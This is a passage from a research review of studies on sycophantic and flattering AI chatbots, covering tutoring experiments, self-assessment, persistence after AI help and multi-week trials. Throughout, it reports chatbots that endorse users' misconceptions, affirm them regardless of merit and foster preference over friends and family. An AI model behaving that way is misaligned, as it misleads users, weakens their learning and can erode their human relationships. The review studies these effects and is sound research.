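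Kasneci and Kasneci discuss three objections: that giving way to a student may be a matter of quality rather than safety, that a tutor may have good reason to follow a teacher's conventions, and that blunt correction can discourage students. They respond that they don't object to warmth or caution, and that they count a reply as a failure only if the chatbot endorses or substantially blurs a misconception after the student presses it to agree. A tutor that praises a student's effort and still says the answer is wrong would therefore not count as failing.

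The paper acknowledges that it has not shown any harm to learning. The students were simulated, so the benchmark can't show whether a real student would keep the false belief or lose it when a teacher marked the next test.

### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* reports an experiment with only 24 participants, all undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each was given two faulty prediction programs and had 10 to 15 minutes to repair each one. They worked on one program with a chatbot that tended to endorse their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot was paired with which program.

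With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one, compared with 5% with the agreeable chatbot. They relied on each chatbot about equally often, but spent about 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable one, compared with 3% for the correcting one.

Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). With the correcting chatbot, their ratings became more accurate overall, and the students moved away from beliefs that had been wrong at the start. The agreeable chatbot produced no significant improvement, and neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already right. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots. The chatbots therefore mainly affected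 a form of calibration, how well students' confidence matched the facts.

Sycophancy seemed to do less harm to students who used chatbots more. In the researchers' model, it lowered the average confidence score by about 22 points for lighter users and about 4 for heavier ones. Experience may protect people, but the evidence is weak because 15 of the 24 students used chatbots daily, leaving very few lighter users.

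The researchers report that 71% of the students did not notice the sycophancy. Half noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another 21% noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. But students correctly felt that they had improved the program less with the agreeable chatbot. They could check the program's performance scores as they worked, whereas a student who asks a chatbot about an essay often has no such score.

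This experiment tested the effect of agreement, and the researchers tried to keep the chatbots similar in other ways. It had no group without a chatbot, so the agreeable chatbot may have failed to help students rather than harmed them. The correcting chatbot also had unusually good information, because another model with access to the solutions had identified the students' misconceptions for it.

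The researchers encouraged students to start from their own theories, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved similarly when people simply asked what was wrong with the code. Students might therefore get more honest feedback by asking "What is wrong with this essay?" than by first saying what they think of it.

### Encouragement and the next message

Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, studied encouragement in tutoring conversations, using 16,851 exchanges between students on a university AI course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. They used an AI model to identify 1,718 cases in which a student was still confused after an explanation, got another reply and then sent a further message.

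Students showed signs of understanding after 10.1% of replies with encouraging language and 11.9% of replies without it. After adjustment for reply length and whether the reply contained an example or analogy, encouragement multiplied the odds of understanding by 1.03, which is practically no effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.67. If 12% of students understood without encouragement, this result would be compatible with anywhere from about 8% to 19% understanding with it.

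The content of the replies seemed to matter more. Examples and analogies roughly doubled the odds of understanding, while each extra 100 words lowered them by about 20%. But the replies were not randomly assigned. Harder questions may have drawn longer answers, and the tutor may have encouraged the students who were most stuck, which would hide a benefit of encouragement.

"Encouraging language" here includes acknowledging that a topic is difficult, so much of it may not be praise. The measure of understanding is also indirect. It counts students who said they understood and students who moved on to a new topic without showing further confusion, some of whom may have given up on the old one.

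A result like this reveals very little about what happens over months. Sharmin and colleagues had to leave out 194 cases in which a confused student sent no further message, and these may include the students who gave up altogether. They also didn't measure how students rated their own ability. A change in that rating could be too small to detect after one reply but still add up over months if it lasted, as in the earlier example of daily flattery.

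Sharmin and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that come closer to testing praise. In one, AI feedback with praise, encouragement and emojis made students less angry and demotivated than neutral feedback did, but didn't necessarily improve their work. In the other, praise and encouragement helped students remember material in a shallow way but made little difference to deeper learning.

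### Overestimating work done with AI

If habitual chatbot users overrate themselves, praise may not be the cause. People who get good results with a chatbot's help may take some of the credit, even if the chatbot never compliments them.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, then asked how many they had solved. In the first study, everyone had to consult ChatGPT on every problem. The second study added a group without AI and offered extra money for accurate estimates.

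| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study, with AI (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

In the second study, people overestimated their scores by just as much without AI as with it, because AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. This result doesn't support the view, which readers often take from these studies, that AI makes people overconfident. It also differs from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, which describes the gap between estimated and actual performance as widening.

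Koch's view has some merit. Nobody could estimate more than 20, so people who had solved 13 problems had less room to overestimate than people who had solved 10. The AI group's average error was 57% of the available room, compared with 38% for the group without AI. Fernandes and colleagues also excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the two groups may not be fully comparable.

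These estimates are about what people achieved with the AI, not what they think they can do alone. In the first study, people also estimated how many problems they would solve without AI. The average was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 afterwards, so an hour or less of successful work with ChatGPT had not raised people's opinion of their unaided ability. They overrated ChatGPT, guessing that it would have solved 17.7 problems alone when it averaged 13.65. Much of the overestimation of their results with the AI may therefore reflect too much trust in ChatGPT.

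In a doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, Ballotti (2026) had participants watch a statistics lecture, practise with constant, delayed or no access to AI, and predict their scores on a test they would take without AI. Those with constant access predicted lower scores than those who had practised without AI. Their lower expectations were at least partly justified, because practising with AI also lowered performance on the test.

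An AI's tone can also affect users' confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgements when an AI system expressed more confidence, and remained so after the AI was removed. A chatbot that explains an essay's faults very confidently might therefore affect how sure the student is of their own judgement, even without praise.

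### Giving up when the help disappears

The evidence that AI help reduces effort is stronger than the evidence that it inflates self-assessment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and a control group worked without it. The assistant had the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

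| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved (AI group / control) | Final problems skipped (AI group / control) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more problems, but in the second and largest experiment that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24).

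The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. The two later experiments fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. Their average effect on skipping problems, weighted toward the more precise experiment, is small, at about d = 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32).

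In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These participants later skipped 13% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to work, even though the groups had performed similarly on the pretest.

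Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either explanation. Some people may simply have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through, especially since their pay didn't depend on their answers. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

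A field experiment that Koch describes suggests that the problem extends beyond a few minutes of online work. Bastani and colleagues gave 994 students access to AI tutors over an academic term. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better while they had it but 17% worse than the control group when they later worked without it. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this loss.

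These results matter for any long-term study of praise because a student who gives up easily after a year of using a flattering chatbot may have received too much praise, too many answers or both.

### Separating praise from help

Researchers sometimes vary praise and help at the same time, which makes their results hard to interpret. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) reports an experiment with 199 people. Some received encouragement and hints from an AI before it revealed the correct answer, while others received direct feedback. The first group was more engaged but learned less. The encouragement may have given people a false sense of progress, or the hints may have taught them less well than direct feedback.

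In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students learned about as much from AI feedback as from educators' feedback, but found the AI's more motivating and less mentally demanding. They also found it clearer and more specific, which may explain their motivation better than its tone does.

A better experiment would vary praise and help independently. For example, 400 students could submit an essay to a chatbot every week for a term. Half would get specific corrections and half only a neutral summary of their essay. Within each group, the chatbot would praise a randomly chosen half of the students regardless of how good their essays were, using the same compliments in both groups. At the end, all students would write an essay without the chatbot, predict its mark and then decide whether to revise it. Researchers could compare the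 predictions with teachers' marks to measure calibration, and time the revisions to measure effort.

Suppose students who got neither praise nor corrections overestimated their final marks by 5 points on average, those who got only corrections by 9, those who got only praise by 11, and those who got both by 15. Corrections would add 4 points to the error and praise would add 6. A simpler study that compared only a chatbot giving both with a neutral summary giving neither would find a 10-point difference, and researchers might attribute all of it to praise.

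Praise might also do more harm when it comes with help, for example because the compliments lead students to credit themselves with the chatbot's corrections. The group that got both would then overestimate by more than 15 points. With 400 students, researchers could reliably detect an average effect of praise of about 0.28 standard deviations, but they would need about 1,600 to detect a difference of the same size between the effects of praise with and without help.

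Outside an experiment, praise may change how much help students get, but fixing the number of essays would prevent this. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side. If students act on such preferences, flattery could reduce their effort by bringing them back for more answers. To test this, researchers could let a second group of students use the chatbot as often as they liked and record how often they asked it to do the work for them.

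## Trials of repeated chatbot use

Several teams have studied people who used a chatbot repeatedly over periods of five days to six weeks. None varied only the praise, but one team compared a chatbot that affirmed its users with one that didn't, and asked people before and after how favourably they saw themselves.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In this trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. They recruited participants to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The group without a chatbot only answered surveys at the start and end.

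All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone. The sycophantic one supported the user's views and reasoning, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tends to affirm people even when not instructed to, so the researchers removed validating language from the neutral replies in a second step.

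That step probably removed compliments too, so the sycophantic group likely received more praise than the neutral group. In a separate one-conversation study of 391 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot much higher than the neutral one on "esteem support", meaning validation and recognition of a person's strengths (d = 0.73). The trial still can't separate the effects of praise from those of agreement.

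The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. The last three p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | .263 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | +0.11 | .080 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | .861 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | .295 |
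| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | .719 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | −0.20 | .022 |
| Preferring the chatbot to close friends and family for advice | +0.19 | .034 |

Three weeks of affirmation did not significantly raise people's ratings of themselves against the average person. The result for ratings against people they knew was closer to significance but could well be chance, particularly because the researchers tested self-ratings in two ways. Intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to admit one might be wrong, hardly differed.

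People felt no more certain of their views after sycophantic conversations than after neutral ones, and their certainty did not rise over the three weeks. This is evidence against a steady build-up of overconfidence, at least about personal dilemmas. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no record of earlier conversations, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

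### How large an effect the trial could have missed

With about 340 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. The trial was more sensitive than that for self-ratings, because the researchers adjusted for how people had rated themselves at the start. A p-value of .263 means that the estimate was about 1.12 standard errors from zero, which gives these rough figures:

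Standard error = 0.06 / 1.12 = 0.054

95% confidence interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.054 = −0.05 to 0.17

Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection = 2.8 × 0.054 = 0.15

Sycophancy probably didn't raise self-ratings against the average person by more than 0.17 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The same calculation gives an interval of −0.01 to 0.23 for self-ratings against specific people. An effect of 0.1 is quite possible for both kinds of rating. The family studies of overvaluation and inflated praise found effects of about 0.08 to 0.12, and this trial had only a 30–60% chance of detecting effects that small.

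Whether a small effect matters depends on how quickly it fades. The conversations were about 1.75 days apart on average. If each one raised people's self-ratings by the same amount, and three-quarters of the accumulated rise survived each day, the rise would have reached over 99% of its final size by the twelfth conversation, so a longer trial would add almost nothing. But if 99% survived each day, the rise would have reached only about a fifth of its final size, and an effect of 0.06 would eventually grow to about 0.3. Three weeks is therefore long enough to rule out a large effect that builds and fades within days, but not one that builds slowly.

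An average can also hide opposite effects. If self-ratings rose by 0.30 in a third of people, fell by 0.12 in another third and stayed the same in the rest, the average change would still be 0.06. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main results did not depend on people's agreeableness, social networks or prior trust in AI advice. They do not list self-esteem among the factors they checked, although it seemed to matter in several of the experiments on children.

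The chatbots in the trial had no memory, so they may also have been less flattering than some that people use every day. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a stored user profile was associated with a 45% increase in agreement sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results differed for other models, and the paper measured replies, not their effects on users.

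### Why one conversation seemed to do more than twelve

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues found that a single short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people rate themselves further above average. It would be strange for twelve conversations not to have the same effect. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because their first experiment also used GPT-4o, but the two studies differed in several other ways.

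The two studies used different comparison groups. Some of Rathje and colleagues' participants talked to a chatbot that contradicted them, which may have lowered their opinion of themselves and made the effect of flattery look larger than it is. Others talked to a chatbot about pets, so their opinions received no attention. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot discussed participants' own lives with them, so if attention alone makes people feel better about themselves, both the neutral and sycophantic groups would have benefited. Comparing the sycophantic group with the group that had no chatbot would help test this, but the main paper compares its self-ratings only with those of the neutral group.

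The topics may matter too. A chatbot's agreement may make people feel intelligent when they defend a view on gun control, because they are showing their knowledge and reasoning. They have less reason to feel clever after admitting that they neglect their sleep, even if the reply is kind. An essay is more like the political argument because it also shows knowledge and reasoning, so the three-week result may not predict well how praise affects students' opinions of their writing.

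Timing is another possible explanation. Rathje and colleagues looked for changes around a single conversation, when people might still have been in a good mood. Ibrahim and colleagues measured self-ratings only at the start and end of the three weeks, so they would have missed a rise that appeared on the first day and disappeared by the second week.

People may also get used to flattery. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a similar behaviour, relationship-seeking, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it either sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, or avoided one. After the first conversation, people rated the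 relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial did not seem to tire of the sycophantic chatbot. They kept reporting that they felt better after conversations than users of the other chatbots did, and they felt increasingly understood. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants felt less understood over time. There is therefore good evidence that people habituate to friendliness, but it is unclear whether they habituate to affirmation in the same way.

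Finally, the two results may not conflict much. If sycophancy raises self-ratings by about 0.1 standard deviations, one study could easily find a significant effect and another miss it. Of the other explanations, the comparison group and the timing seem the most likely, though nobody can separate them using these data. Researchers could separate them fairly cheaply by assigning comparison participants to either a neutral chatbot or one that talks about pets, and asking everyone for self-ratings after the first, sixth and twelfth conversations and again a week later.

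### Comparing people with the chatbot

The clearest harm in the three-week trial was that people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, although they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends and family seemed less understanding in comparison with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction between the groups.

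However, the researchers could not assign the gap at random. Someone who was falling out with their friends might rate them as less understanding and also be less satisfied with seeing them, without the first causing the second. If the explanation is right, a student used to a chatbot's praise might find a teacher's ordinary comments cold, even if the student's opinion of their own essays hasn't changed. No known trial has tested this.

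People in the sycophantic group also became more willing to ask the chatbot for advice. The gap between their willingness to consult it and their willingness to consult people close to them was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. This fits the prediction that users come to depend on validation. However, the shift appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quickly formed preference than a growing need.

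In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The experiments in which extra flattery added little to people's satisfaction compared sycophantic chatbots with ordinary ones, which were already fairly flattering. The neutral chatbot in this study lacked even the usual validation, which may explain the different result. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

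Kirk and colleagues found a pattern closer to dependence. Although the relationship-seeking chatbots became less engaging, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale. It rose for every version of the chatbot, but slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones, and mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

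Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" a chatbot more while "liking" it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. Like the museum study of children's craving for praise, the trial doesn't show that praise creates a craving, because they did not vary praise separately. But attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions and weaker with the most extreme ones. If praise works the same way, a chatbot that slightly overrates every essay could be more habit-forming than one that praises lavishly.

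### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, but did not vary the chatbot's praise.

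*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the same trial and lists its preregistered questions, which were about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use. None was about how accurately people judge themselves, how hard they work or how they respond to failure.

None of the randomised differences had a significant effect on these four outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four, whichever group they were in. This second result is a correlation, because nobody was assigned an amount of use. The average person used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for nearly 28. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start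 can't rule out the second explanation, because someone's life can get worse during the month.

The trial also shows that results can depend on the analysis. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that, after adjusting for daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. But the expressive voice had led people to chat for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for typing. When researchers adjust for something the treatment has changed, they are no longer comparing the groups they created at random. The revised paper reports no significant effects of voice or topic.

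The trial found that the voices and topics made no detectable difference. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of using ordinary ChatGPT, including any praise it gave, changed the participants.

### Five days of personalised advice

Du and colleagues predicted that flattery based on personal details would do more harm than generic flattery. In a closely related trial by Google DeepMind researchers, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third group's had no personal information.

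Personalisation did not affect general self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can cope with difficulties and reach their goals. The estimates were d = −0.09 for the chatbot with summaries and 0.00 for the one with a profile. Judging by the standard errors, increases of more than about 0.06 and 0.15, respectively, are unlikely. These estimates are fairly precise, but they don't isolate the effect of personalised praise, because the researchers told the chatbots how to use personal details without telling them to flatter people. Self-efficacy is also broader than a student's opinion of their essays, and five days is a very short time.

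Many other measures changed by about the same amount in all three groups. With each day, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it. All three groups used a chatbot, so familiarity may explain some of this change. But the change does not suggest that people quickly learn to discount what a chatbot tells them. If a student comes to see a chatbot as more competent over time, later compliments could influence the student more than early ones, even if the student enjoys them less.

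### Longer trials, children and failure

The longest trial of repeated chatbot use in this group lasted six weeks. According to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to use an AI well-being app called Flourish or to join a waiting list. They tested the app as a whole, so they could not separate any effect of its encouragement from the effects of its exercises and advice.

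Two other trials measured social lives or well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships, though a trial with 183 participants could have missed a moderate effect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gave people in a sample of 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation and questioned them again weeks later. Three-quarters of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

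Researchers have occasionally tracked behaviour too. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested a chatbot that coached people to be more active, with varying levels of empathy. Participants' reported step counts rose by about 67 for each day they were enrolled, while their self-efficacy showed no significant trend. These changes were not compared with those of people who had no chatbot, so the coaching may not have caused them. But they suggest that effort can change while people's confidence in themselves stays the same, so a long trial of praise would need to measure both.

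The term-long experiment with AI tutors described earlier measured how well students performed without help, but it varied the kind of help they received, not the praise. Liu and colleagues measured persistence, but only after one session of 10 to 15 minutes. No known trial of repeated use has tested whether flattered users try again after failing at something.

No known trial has followed children who use a flattering chatbot either, even for a few weeks. Researchers would have good reason to hesitate before giving children inflated feedback for a school year, since Forsyth and colleagues' encouraging messages seemed to lower struggling students' exam scores. Researchers could instead remove undeserved praise from a chatbot that children already use, for a randomly chosen half of the children.
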